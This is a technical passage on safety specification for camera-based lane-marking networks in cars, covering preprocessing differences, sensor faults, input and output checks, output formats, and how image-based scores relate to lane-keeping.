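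The name of a resizing routine does not fully specify it, because libraries can implement routines of the same name differently. A classification network trained with one library's "bilinear" resizing was right on 76.6% of test images resized with that routine, 75.3% with the other library's routine of the same name, and about 72% with the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel. Picking the routine at random during training kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% for all six routines tested. This precaution takes little effort and is useful for a team that does not yet know which chip the car will have.

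On street scenes, where a network had to assign each pixel to a class such as road or car, resizing lowered the score by at most 0.06 points. This is weak evidence that resizing is safe for lane markings, because the dataset counts painted lines as part of the road, so a network could miss every line without lowering its score. Suppose a team shrinks the example camera's image to 320 × 180. A line 12 cm wide and 60 m ahead is 2 pixels wide in the original. The nearest-pixel method keeps one column in four, so it drops the line from about half of the remaining rows. An averaging method keeps the line in every row, but at half the contrast or less.

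The same street-scene networks lost 2.7 to 4.7 points when the test software enlarged or rounded the network's intermediate arrays differently. The input array was identical, so the specification also has to name the software that runs the network. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports a similar loss of 3.2 points after a network was moved to a small computer, and attributes it to sampling positions that were off by a fraction of a cell. In a lane network with cells 8 pixels wide, an offset of half a cell is 4 pixels, or 8 cm at 20 m.

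Changing an image's proportions can be much worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared two ways of fitting the same ultrasound images to the same networks. The average error was 49.5 mm when the software stretched the images and 16.6 mm when it kept their proportions and filled the remaining space with padding. Every measurement from a stretched image was too small. If the example camera's image were squeezed into a square, software that still used the old calibration would measure a 3.5 m lane as 2.0 m wide.

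A routine update from the camera's supplier may change the ISP settings, which can improve or worsen the perception model's results. In *POS-ISP* (2026), camera processing optimised for the detection task generally gave better results on real low-light images than the camera's own processing. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different mobile device models, partly because of compression and ISPs.

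In driving, the effect of the camera is harder to isolate because cars with different cameras usually also drive on different roads. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports a significant drop in performance when a network trained on simulated images was applied to real ones, although the simulated cameras copied the real setup. It attributes most of the drop to the sensor data and less to the surroundings. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) isolates the camera better by recording the same simulated scenes at the same moment with two camera arrangements. A lane marking team could do the same on a real road by mounting the old and new cameras side by side.

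ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify differences between the development environment and the car's own computer, and to evaluate their effect on the safety requirements. In Hawkins's traffic sign example, the training images come from a different camera than the one in the car, which is justified on the grounds that the resolution is identical and the performance characteristics are comparable. For lane markings, the comparable characteristics would have to include at least the tone curve and the focal length. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, many preprocessing units and data pipelines are rated "QM", which means that the usual safety analysis gave them no special safety requirements. A changed tone curve could therefore be deployed in cars without a safety review.

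### Faults in the camera and the data stream

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) collects such faults and presents 41 routines that insert them into recorded camera images. The strengths of the simulated faults are mostly rules of thumb that nobody has yet calibrated against damaged cameras. The collection is still useful as a checklist, and a few of the faults have surprising effects on lane marking recognition.

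A single dead pixel among 921,600 hardly matters, but some sensor faults cause a bright vertical line through the whole image. If that line is in the middle column of the example camera's image, the part below the horizon looks exactly like a straight marking that runs under the centre of the car. Another fault removes the lower half of the frame, which in this camera contains the entire road.

A frozen frame may be the most dangerous fault, because the image has no visible defect. If the car points 1° away from the direction of the lane at 100 km/h, it drifts sideways at 0.48 m per second and crosses its 0.8 m of spare room in less than 1.7 seconds, while the model's output still places it in the middle of the lane. Possenti and colleagues also simulate delays of up to 8 frames. In the example car, 8 frames take 0.27 seconds, during which the car travels 7.4 m.

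To test whether faults matter for a whole vehicle, Tian and colleagues modeled 16 types of camera fault, as well as laser scanner faults, and injected them into Baidu Apollo, an automated driving system. They ran the same drives with and without the faults so they could tell which safety violations the faults caused. In tests with a real vehicle, they reproduced more than 60% of the violations found in simulation. Apollo combines cameras with laser scanners, whereas the example car has no backup for its camera.

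### Checks before the network runs

Software can inspect each frame before the network processes it. In *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), simple rules about the distribution of brightness detected a covered lens on a camera for field robots and stopped further analysis. The example car might use the following checks, whose limits are illustrative.

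| Check | Rule | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 720 × 1280 × 3 integers of 8 bits | Incomplete or wrongly sized frames |
| Frame counter and time stamp | Counter rises by 1, time stamps 28 to 38 milliseconds apart | Lost, late or misordered frames |
| Repetition | Not identical to the previous frame | Frozen picture |
| Brightness | Mean between 5 and 250 | Covered lens, failed exposure control |
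| Noise | Below a limit that depends on the gain | Failing sensor |
| Sharpness | Enough contrast between neighbouring pixels | Poor focus, condensation |
| Stuck pixels | No pixel constant for 1,000 frames while its neighbours change | Dead pixels and columns |

The table has no range check because an 8-bit integer cannot fall outside 0 to 255. Such a check becomes useful after normalisation, where it would detect a missing division by 255.

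The repetition check is meant to catch an old picture that a faulty program sends with a new number. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) shows the limits of a counter. In a test with substituted frames, the counter check raised a false alarm over a lost data packet, and it missed the start of the substitution because the first false frame continued the numbering.

In Hawkins's design, rejecting an image can trigger a safe state of the larger system, so the rules must not reject images too readily. The example camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a rule that wrongly rejects one frame in 100,000 does so about once an hour. The car could tolerate three rejected frames in a row, during which it travels 2.8 m, and hand over to the driver if the fourth is also rejected.

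Exposure limits from photography don't suit a car's camera. *SEE* (2025) gives criteria for a well-exposed picture, including a mean brightness between 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and nearly equal means for the three colours. The wet asphalt in the example frame has a brightness of about 0.17 and the worn paint 0.32, so a brightness check with these limits would probably reject the frame, along with most frames recorded at night.

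Random noise, on the other hand, meets both criteria almost perfectly. Its mean is 0.5 in every colour and hardly varies from frame to frame, because each colour has 921,600 values. It also has the right format and enough contrast between neighbouring pixels to pass the sharpness check. The noise check should reject it, but blurring the noise until neighbouring values differ about as much as in a real picture may produce a frame that passes every check in the table. A detector of unfamiliar images might still flag that frame.

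A camera that points in the wrong direction but still takes sharp pictures is harder to detect. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the texture and brightness of surveillance camera images, and explicitly excludes cameras that someone has turned or moved without changing these overall values. Suppose a knock turns the example camera 3° to the side. The picture shifts by 52 pixels, or 1.05 m at a distance of 20 m, which is more than the car's margin. Every frame still shows a well-lit road in focus. On a long straight road, software could detect that the lane lines keep meeting 52 pixels away from the expected point, but it must first find the lane lines.

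## How scenes and arrays correspond, and where they do not

When a camera is knocked out of alignment, the arrays it produces still look normal but represent different road positions than before. Writing the relation between the road and the array as a function makes such cases easier to reason about.

### From the road to the array

Let s be a scene described with the attributes of the semantic input space, such as a wet country road with a dashed line 1.8 m to the left. Let n be the incidental variation, meaning everything that affects the picture but that the description of s leaves open. Sensor noise belongs to n, and so do the exact pattern of missing paint and the position of each raindrop on the lens. The camera and its processing act as a function R that yields an array x, and the network f turns this array into an output:

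x = R(s, n), output = f(x) = f(R(s, n)).

Whether something belongs to s or n depends on the attribute list. Adding tar seams to the list, for example, moves them from n to s.

A safety requirement is about s. Let b(s) be the true distance from the camera to the left boundary, and let f(x) be the distance the network reports. A requirement might limit the error to, say, 0.2 m:

|f(R(s, n)) − b(s)| ≤ 0.2 m for every scene s in the ODD and every n that can occur there.

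The network receives x but never s, so the requirement constrains it only on the arrays that R can produce. Nobody can write down this set, because that would require knowing every road in the ODD in every state of wear and weather. A team can collect members of the set by driving around with the camera, but it has no general procedure for deciding whether the camera could have produced a given array.

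*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) likewise concludes that specifying the correct output for every possible input is feasible only for trivial applications. It assigns each input a probability of occurring within the ODD, which makes it possible to limit how often errors occur.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the correct answers directly on arrays. A perception task is a function T from inputs X to outputs Y, and a component C is meant to approximate T. A misperception is an input x with an output that differs from T(x). This definition suits testing, because a test set consists of arrays with answers, but it assumes that the array determines the answer. In the notation above, T must satisfy T(R(s, n)) = b(s) for all s and n, which is impossible if two scenes with different boundaries can yield the same array.

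Salay and colleagues describe the road and the vehicle separately, as states. They treat weather and light as "perception-only" conditions, which make misperceptions more likely without restricting how the car behaves. For the example car, rain changes x but should not move the reported boundary.

An earlier paper, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019), presents the same relations as a triangle whose corners are the real situation, the sensor data and the concept. The sensor leads from the situation to the data, as R does, and the perception algorithm leads from the data to the concept, as f does. The third side connects the concept directly with real situations and so defines what the concept means. For a lane boundary, this side is b(s), together with a convention such as "measure to the inner edge of the paint". No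 software in the car computes b(s), but engineers need it to judge whether the camera and the algorithm together produce the right answer.

### Where the correspondence breaks down

A single scene can produce many different arrays. Suppose the car is parked and noise lets each value take only two neighbouring levels. The same view of the road can then give 2^2,764,800 different frames, a number with about 832,000 digits. The network should output practically the same boundary for all of them, but no test can cover them all. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) shows a pedestrian detector that no longer found the person right in front of the car after scattered black and white pixels were added to a street image, although a human could still see the person easily.

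The opposite case, one array for two scenes, is harder to repair. Suppose a film of water covers a worn line and reflects the grey sky so evenly that paint and asphalt have the same pixel values. Another road has new asphalt with no line painted yet, and under the same film of water the camera delivers the same array. A network has to give the same output for both roads, so it is wrong about one of them. If 70% of such frames come from worn lines, the best possible network reports a line every time and is wrong in the other 30%. More training cannot lower this figure. Noise that hides the remaining contrast has almost the same effect, even when the arrays are not identical.

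Positions can be ambiguous too. A flat road seen from a height of 1.4 m looks the same as a road 5% smaller in every dimension seen from 1.33 m. If heavy luggage lowers the camera by 7 cm, a boundary 1.71 m away in a 3.33 m lane can produce the same array as a boundary 1.8 m away in a 3.5 m lane seen from the normal height. An answer of 1.755 m, halfway between the two, is within 0.2 m of both. In general, a network can meet the 0.2 m limit for an array only if the boundary's position varies by no more than 0.4 m across all the scenes that could have produced that array.

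Where scenes and arrays do not correspond, the team has to change something other than the network's weights. It can add a sensor, feed the network a sequence of frames in case the line was visible 50 m earlier, add "unknown" as a permitted output, or exclude the conditions that cause the problem from the operational design domain (ODD).

The car can also take the ambiguity into account while driving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried this in a simulator in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Their car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, using the lane network LaneNet and the object detector Yolo. From recorded outputs and true states, they trained a program to estimate the set of car states that could have produced a given output, which they call a preimage. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set. The correction kept the car safe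 in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average.

Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to preimages that did not fully match the network's behaviour. They rely on experts to name the relevant environmental factors, and they can check the preimage for missing states only against data. If the experts overlook luggage, the preimage may not include the 1.71 m boundary.

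Other arrays match no scene. The network is defined for every array of the right format, so it returns a list of curve coefficients even for random noise. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assign such inputs to a "garbage class" when defining the correct answers. A lane network without such a class cannot give a correct output for these arrays.

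It is not always clear what belongs in the garbage class. Suppose a faulty memory buffer joins the upper rows of an old frame to the lower rows of a new one, 70 rows below the horizon, where the road is 20 m away. If the car drifted 0.48 m sideways between the two frames, both lane lines jump by 24 pixels at the join. An engineer would call this frame corrupt, but a road crew could in principle paint lines with such a jump.

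Finally, the vocabulary has no terms for some scenes. After light snowfall, traffic clears two dark wheel tracks and leaves a white strip between them. Drivers steer by the tracks, and the edges of the strip look like lane lines. An attribute list such as the one for the example car has "snowfall" for the weather and "line hidden by traffic" for other vehicles, but no entry for a path that drivers have made themselves. The output has the same gap if its type codes stand only for solid, dashed and double lines. The network will probably report one of those, and the data format does not indicate that anything is missing. It is also unclear whether b(s) should be the painted line under the snow or the edge of the track that everyone follows. Czarnecki and Salay call this conceptual uncertainty and suggest measuring it through expert review or through how often labellers disagree.

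### Distance between arrays and difference in meaning

If small changes to an array never changed its meaning, a team could test one frame and extend the result to all nearby frames. Deciding which frames are nearby requires a measure of distance. One common measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. Another is the largest change in any single value.

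Suppose a lorry hides all of the left line in a frame except one distant dash. The dash covers 4 × 20 pixels and is 60 levels brighter than the asphalt. Erasing it changes 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 values by 60 each, a Euclidean distance of √(240 × 60²) ≈ 930. Brightening the whole frame by 10 levels changes all 2,764,800 values, a distance of √(2,764,800 × 10²) ≈ 16,600. The table adds a worn dash of the same size with a contrast of only 5 levels, and a single pixel that changes from 40 to 255 in all three colours.

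| Change to the frame | Euclidean distance | Largest single change | Effect on the road shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 10 levels | 16,600 | 10 | None |
| Erase a dash with a contrast of 60 levels | 930 | 60 | The line disappears |
| Erase a worn dash with a contrast of 5 levels | 77 | 5 | The line disappears |
| One pixel jumps from 40 to 255 | 372 | 215 | None |

By Euclidean distance, brightening the frame is about 18 times as large a change as erasing the clear dash. Measuring the largest change in any single value reverses this order, but it also ranks the dead pixel as the biggest change of all and the loss of the worn dash as the smallest. No threshold on either measure separates the harmless changes from the harmful ones.

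If ordinary noise makes each value vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 levels, two frames of an unchanging road are about 7,000 apart in Euclidean distance. That is more than seven times the distance between a frame with the clear dash and the same frame with the dash erased.

Constructing a distance between images that is aligned with meaning is as hard as solving the recognition task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with meaning if every image is closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance, anyone could recognise new images without error by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

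They also showed that making a network insensitive to small changes can cause errors if the size of a change is measured in the wrong way. One network for handwritten digits was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the correct original answer for 87% of the test images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered images by hand within this limit until people read a different digit, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of these images. The guarantee was valid, but it covered alterations that changed the image's meaning. A similar guarantee for a lane network could mean that it continues to report a line after the paint has gone.

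Some theorems about small changes cover all possible arrays and may not hold for road pictures alone. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that for any classifier of n × n images, a small change is enough to reclassify nearly every image in all classes but one. The Euclidean size of this change grows only with √n, while the distance between two random images grows with n. But road pictures are such a tiny share of these images that the theorem allows a classifier to be stable on all of them or on none.

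Measures based on human vision come closer to what is needed. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses one that estimates how much visual information a change destroys. Its value is 0 for changes that are invisible or improve the picture, and it takes into account that brightening helps in a dark image but can hide objects in a bright one. Experiments in which about 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in altered images showed how much change people tolerate, with a limit of 0.84 for artificial frost. The paper requires that the network's accuracy not drop within this range.

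For lane markings, researchers would have to repeat the experiment and ask people where the line is. Even then, a single score for the whole image would barely change if a dash covering 80 of the 921,600 pixels were lost.

A small distance does allow a limited conclusion about a known line. A change with a Euclidean size of 100 that falls entirely on the 240 values of the dash shifts them by about 6.5 levels on average. A dash with a contrast of 60 remains visible, but the worn one can vanish. The safe distance therefore differs from line to line, and setting it requires knowing what the picture shows.

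### Labels, simulators and other bridges

Distance between arrays is a poor guide to meaning, so engineers need other ways to connect arrays with meaning. Four are in use or under study.

| Bridge | Leads from | Leads to | What the team has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A recorded array | A statement about the road | People can read the road correctly from the picture |
| Simulator | Chosen scene parameters | An array | The network reacts to the array as it would to a real one |
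| Generative image model | A text or a recorded picture | An array | The new picture fits the text or the old label |
| Concept classifier | Numbers inside the network | A named concept | The classifier responds to the concept itself |

People who label images see x, not s. On the wet road where the worn line is invisible, they have to guess, as the network does, unless they can look at other frames. Their errors can affect both the network's training and the labels used to test it. Suppose the convention is to mark the inner edge of the paint, but a labelling team marks the outer edge of lines 12 cm wide. A network trained on these labels learns to report boundaries 12 cm too far out. A test with labels from the same team shows none of this error, although it takes up more than half of the 0.2 m limit. Random slips of a few pixels would largely average out over thousands of frames, but finding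 the constant offset requires measurements that do not come from the images, such as surveyors' records of where the paint lies on a stretch of road.

A simulator avoids this problem because the position of the line is one of its settings. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi describe searching over such settings to test an emergency braking system. They varied the brightness and the position of a car in the scene, spread test points evenly over these parameters, generated an image for each point and noted which images the network misclassified. The search was feasible because it covered a few parameters instead of all the pixel values.

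The simulator, however, replaces R with an imitation. If it draws every worn dash in a uniform pale grey, the network may do well on simulated dashes and miss real ones, which are patchy. The network can then pass the simulated test and still fail on the road. Failures that occur only in simulation waste time but are less serious. To estimate the risk, a team can rebuild a recorded drive in the simulator and compare the network's outputs on the real and simulated frames. This comparison matters more than how realistic the simulated frames look to people. If the reported boundaries differ by up to 5 cm, a simulated test should enforce a limit of 15 cm instead of 20 cm. The result holds only for the conditions in the comparison.

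Generative image models create images from text or alter existing ones. A generated image of a worn dashed line in the rain may look convincing, but the line has no true position in metres because there was never a road or a camera. Altering a recorded frame from dry to wet is more useful, since the original label still applies as long as the line does not shift by even a few pixels.

Using another AI model to check whether the picture matches the text can introduce consistent errors into a dataset. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that random mistakes in labels from models that connect images and language can cancel out. Consistent mistakes do not, for example if the model always reports "sky" and "clouds" together. A model that mistakes all shiny asphalt for wet asphalt would distort a lane dataset in the same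 way.

Concept classifiers use the numbers that a network already computes. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (Schwalbe, 2022), a thesis on pedestrian detection, starts from the fact that safety rules use words such as "eye" and "leg", while a network's input and intermediate results are only numbers. At an intermediate layer, the network has a list of numbers for each small region of the image. Schwalbe trained a weighted sum of these numbers to indicate whether the region shows a certain body part, without changing the original network. The weights form a vector that represents the concept.

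With these vectors, an engineer can check whether a network encodes a relevant concept and whether it treats related concepts similarly. In the networks that Schwalbe examined, the vector for "arm" was closer to the one for "leg" than to the one for "eye". The engineer can also monitor whether a network follows rules such as "a body part should belong to a person". This monitoring uncovered a substantial share of the detection errors in two networks. A lane network could have classifiers for paint, tar seams and reflections. If the network reports a line in a region that the classifiers identify as a reflection, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

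The error may be in the classifier. On two detectors with the same design, the best overlap between the regions marked as "leg" and the true ones was 0.28 and 0.20, and for "eye" it was 0.25 and 0.15. (Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area covered by both regions.) At 0.28, two regions of equal size share only about 44% of their area. A different type of network reached 0.42 for "leg". These figures are from 2022, and body parts are harder to outline than painted lines, but an argument that relies on such a classifier needs to include the classifier's error rate as well as the network's.

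More recently, Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that models that base their final decision on concept scores can be accurate even if the "concepts" are random combinations of internal numbers. Enough random combinations preserve the original information, and the last step of the model can recover it. Good lane detection is therefore no evidence that a score labelled "tar seam" has anything to do with tar seams. The scores also become unreliable if the images used to teach the concept differ from those in the application, as they would if "wet road" came from photographs taken by pedestrians. One check is to train a simple program to tell the two sets of images apart, and to trust the concept less the more easily the program succeeds.

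Feifel instead builds body-part concepts into the pedestrian detector during training, using labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, so the concepts become part of the detector's own calculation. But an explanation can reflect a network's calculation faithfully and still use concepts that people cannot interpret, as *FaCT* (2025) notes about its own concept-based model. Formal verification uses a related classifier, the input property characterizer, to restrict a proof to frames with a certain property, and the same doubts apply to it.

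### Whether a large dataset can replace the description

Every bridge depends on concepts that somebody chose, so one might prefer to rely on recordings from real cars instead. With enough recordings, road types, weather and wear would appear in their true proportions, along with things nobody thought to list. This idea has some statistical support, because an error rate can be bounded without a list of attributes. If a network makes no dangerous error on 3 million frames drawn independently from real traffic, then with 95% confidence it makes fewer than one such error per million frames on that kind of traffic.

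One error in a million frames would still mean an error about every nine hours of driving. Three million consecutive frames are only 28 hours of video and far from independent, so the test has to be much larger. Rare conditions are the bigger problem. A combination of conditions that appears once in 10 million frames has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of 3 million, but a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would encounter it more than 4 million times a year.

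A larger sample helps with rare conditions, but the network on the wet road will still be wrong in 30% of the ambiguous frames. Czarnecki and Salay partly agree with the objection, since they hold that only extensive field testing and data collection can reveal relevant situations that nobody could have constructed from existing knowledge. But they also recommend labelling the data with additional scene features, because a team can then see from the counts which situations are missing or too rare.

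A dataset can replace the description of n, but not the description of s. Recordings capture the texture of worn paint and the glitter of rain better than any list, but they do not define where the ODD ends, or when a change to the road or the camera has made them out of date. The input probabilities in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* also refer to an ODD that someone has to state. Frames recorded in Germany, however many there are, do not show what a yellow line means in the United States. Each frame used to train or test the network this way also needs a correct answer, so someone has to decide whether a boundary lies at the inner edge of the paint, in the middle or at the outer edge.

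## Specifying the output: from numbers to lane boundaries on the road

After deciding which edge of the paint counts as the lane boundary, a team must choose the format in which the network outputs that boundary. Every format leaves out something found on real roads, and the steering software receives only what the format can express.

### Output formats and the roads they can describe

For the example camera, a pixel mask holds 921,600 scores, and further software has to join the high-scoring pixels into lines. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) reports that a reverse-engineering study found that the Tesla Model S used this approach.

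The meaning of a high score in an output mask depends on the labels used in training, even if two masks have the same dimensions and value range. *VH-HFCN based Parking Slot and Lane Markings Segmentation on Panoramic Surround View* (2018) labels the blank gaps in a dashed line as part of the line, so a high score means that a line runs through that spot, painted or not. *LineNet* (2018) labels gaps and hidden stretches in the same way, so a network trained on those labels cannot distinguish a gap in the paint from paint behind a lorry. *Flexible multitask deep learning for lane-aware panoptic segmentation in autonomous driving* (Pasupathi and Palanisamy, 2026) trains networks to mark whole areas, namely the car's own lane and the lanes to its left and right. The boundary is then the edge where two areas meet.

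Other networks output one position per image row for each line, which takes less computation. They assume that a lane line crosses each row only once, which is false for a line that runs sideways across the image in a hairpin bend. If the network uses every tenth row of the example image, seven numbers describe a line from 20 m to the horizon. A related type starts from a straight line and adds a sideways offset for each row.

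Curve coefficients are the most compact format. Sato and Chen mention a bias towards straight lines, which arises because most lines in the training data are straight. Coefficients also don't specify where a line ends. The list 1.80, 0, 0.0005, 2 puts a dashed line 21.8 m to the left at a distance of 200 m, where the camera recorded nothing useful. The specification therefore needs a range, such as 4 to 60 m, and a way to report that a line stops earlier.

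*Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), describes how research has since moved towards lists of 3D points and graphs of connected lanes. *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* (2026) uses the dataset OpenLane-V2, in which each piece of lane has a centreline and two boundaries, all given as ordered points. Each boundary is solid, dashed or "non-visible", and links show which pieces of lane connect. A merge is two pieces that lead into the same third piece. Zhao and colleagues warn that such graphs are costly to label and difficult to evaluate.

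| Format | A merge | A double line | "No line here" or "line not seen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | Two strips that join, without any record of which lane continues | Two strips, but a 12 cm gap is only 2.4 pixels wide at 50 m | No marked pixels in either case |
| One position per row | Two lines whose positions meet | Two lines, or one with a type code | The same "none" entry |
| Curve coefficients | Two curves that happen to meet | Two curves, or one with a type code | No curve in either case |
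| Connected point lists | Explicit | Separate type for each lane's side | Depends on the type codes |

The last column matters most for safety. On a country road without paint, a lane-keeping system can stay off, but if glare hides an existing line, it needs to tell the driver at once. ASAM's *open_simulation_interface* (2022), a format for exchanging road and sensor data between simulation programs, has one code for a boundary without a line and another for a boundary of unknown type. However, "unknown" describes the type of a boundary the sensor has detected. A boundary lost in glare is missing from the list of detected boundaries, just like one that does not exist. For the example car, each side of the lane should have a status with three values, "found", "none here" and "cannot tell", and the training labels have to make the same distinction.

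ASAM has no code for double lines, because each lane defines its own side of the boundary. Where a solid line runs beside a dashed one, the lane next to the dashes gets "dashed" and the other gets "solid", which matches the traffic rules for such pairs.

### From pixels to metres

If the network reports positions in the image, other software has to convert them. For a level camera above a flat road, a road point v rows below the horizon and u columns to the left of the image centre lies

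z = 1,000 × 1.4 / v metres ahead and y = z × u / 1,000 metres to the left.

The 1,000 is the focal length in pixels, and the 1.4 is the camera's height in metres. The rule gives these values for three points on the dashed line of the example frame.

| Rows below horizon | Columns left of centre | Distance ahead | Position to the left | Effect of 5 pixels sideways | Effect of 1 pixel in height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
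| 140 | 185 | 10 m | 1.85 m | 0.05 m | 0.07 m in distance |
| 70 | 100 | 20 m | 2.00 m | 0.10 m | 0.3 m in distance |
| 28 | 61 | 50 m | 3.05 m | 0.25 m | Nearly 2 m in distance |

A curve through the three points has the coefficients 1.80, 0 and 0.0005. The first coefficient, 1.80 m, is the line's position directly beside the camera, which the camera cannot record because the bottom row of the image shows the road 3.9 m ahead. If the farthest point is 5 pixels too far left, the coefficients become 1.84, −0.006 and 0.0007. The position beside the camera changes by only 4 cm, but the radius of the bend drops from 1,000 m to about 700 m. Fitting more points reduces the effect. One error figure for a whole line is still of little use, and ASAM provides fields for the error of each boundary point and the confidence in each segment.

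The complete rule for the example car might read: "When the exposure began, the inner edge of the nearest line on the left was y metres to the left of the camera, for every distance z from 4 to 60 m." The rule has to include both the reference point and the sign of y.

The conversion is very sensitive to the camera's pitch. When braking tips the example camera down by 0.5°, every road point moves up by about 9 rows in the image. The point at 50 m is then 19 rows below the assumed horizon, so the software places it 73 m ahead and calculates a width of 5.1 m for the 3.5 m lane there. Tipping the camera up by the same angle puts the point at 38 m and makes the lane 2.7 m wide. On a straight road, tipping down may do little harm, because both boundaries move outwards and the middle of the lane hardly shifts. In the bend with a radius of 1,000 m, however, the software would calculate a radius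 of about 1,450 m from the point at 50 m, and a car that relied on this value would steer too little.

Hills have a similar effect. If the road rises by 0.5 m over the next 50 m, the software places a point 50 m away at 78 m. Sato and Chen had to work out the conversion separately for each scene in their experiments, because the camera's position and the tilt of the ground differed. Some recent networks include the conversion. *HSDF-Lane* (2026) models the height of the road, and *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) uses several frames. They can handle hills that the simple rule cannot, but the conversion is then part of the trained weights, so an engineer can no longer look up which pitch the software assumed.

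### Plausibility checks and the true cases they reject

Some outputs have the right format but describe no usable lane. If the left boundary has the coefficients 1.8, −0.05, 0 and the right one −1.7, 0.02, 0, the two lines cross 50 m ahead. If the left boundary is 0.4 m away and the right one 0.5 m, perhaps because the network has mistaken two tar seams for paint, the lane is 0.9 m wide, less than half the width of the car.

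Simple checks catch such outputs, but each of them also rejects some correct ones. The limits here are illustrative.

| Check | Rule | Wrong output it catches | Correct output it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 2.5 to 4.5 m | Tar seams reported as lines | Narrow lane at roadworks |
| Order | Left boundary stays left of the right one up to 50 m | Crossing boundaries | Lane that ends at a merge |
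| Parallel course | Width changes by less than 0.5 m over 30 m | Wrong camera pitch | Lane that widens before an exit |
| Curvature | Sideways acceleration under 4 m/s² at the current speed | Curve fitted to a reflection | Sharp bend that the car is approaching too fast |
| Change between frames | Boundary moves sideways by less than 0.1 m | Jump from the line to a seam | Lane change, when another line becomes the left boundary |

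The curvature check is the most awkward of these because, at 100 km/h, it rejects every bend with a radius under about 190 m, including those where the driver most needs a warning.

At roadworks, even correct output can fail several checks at once. Open Simulation Interface's *OSI KPIs definitions* allow for "free markings" that run across several lanes at construction sites. If the software responds to a failed check by reusing the last accepted output, the car may go on following the old white lines while the temporary yellow ones lead elsewhere. Reporting "cannot tell" is safer. The team could also relax the limits whenever the network reports yellow lines, but then the limits would also be relaxed when the network mistakes a white line under a street lamp for a yellow one.

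An output format that separates logical boundaries from physical ones, as ASAM does, removes part of the problem. At any point along the road, two neighbouring lanes have exactly one logical boundary between them, but zero or more physical boundaries. At roadworks, a network could output both the white and the yellow line as physical boundaries, and the yellow one as the logical boundary. The width check would then apply only to the lane the car is supposed to use.

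Checks of this kind cannot detect an error that leaves the lane geometry plausible. If both boundaries are 0.8 m too far to the left, the lane is still 3.5 m wide and its boundaries are still parallel and smooth.

### Pixel scores and driving

Developers usually compare lane networks by scores calculated in the image. *LanePerf* (2025) describes the F1 score as the most commonly used. It combines the share of reported lines that are correct with the share of true lines that the network found. A reported line, drawn as a strip in the image, typically counts as correct if its overlap with the true line is at least 0.5. In the older TuSimple benchmark, a point counts as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the true line. For the example camera, 20 pixels correspond to 0.2 m at a distance of 10 m and 1.0 m at 50 m.

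Sato and Chen tested whether such scores predict how well a car stays in its lane. They labelled 100 one-second clips of real driving and connected four lane detection networks to the steering software of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. For each frame, the network detected the lines, the software calculated a steering angle, a simple motion model calculated the car's new position, and a program warped the recorded image to match that position. They measured the car's largest distance from the lane centre within the second. They then repeated the test with a patch on the road designed to mislead the network.

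| Network and output format | F1, normal road | Largest deviation, normal road | F1, with patch | Largest deviation, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN, pixel mask | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast, position per row | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT, straight line plus offsets | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet, curve coefficients | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |

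PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 score both on normal roads and with the patch. But it kept the car about as close to the centre as the other models did on normal roads, and closer than any of them with the patch.

The correlations between the pixel scores and the deviation are harder to interpret. On normal roads, they ranged from −0.55 to −0.65. Because the deviation is an error in metres, a negative correlation should mean that higher scores went with smaller deviations. Sato and Chen concluded instead that better scores may have gone with worse driving, which would fit if they reversed the sign without mentioning it. The comparison of the four networks is therefore better evidence than the correlations on normal roads. With the patch, the correlations were between −0.28 and 0.08, and most were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

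Measuring errors in metres instead of pixels helped only a little. The average distance between reported and true lines, seen from above, had a mean correlation with the deviation of 0.41 on normal roads and 0.29 with the patch. Distant points have large errors but little influence on the steering. The result of a short simulation correlated more strongly with the deviation, at 0.59 on normal roads and 0.95 with the patch. In this simulation, the car steers by the network's output for a single frame and then by the true lane centre.

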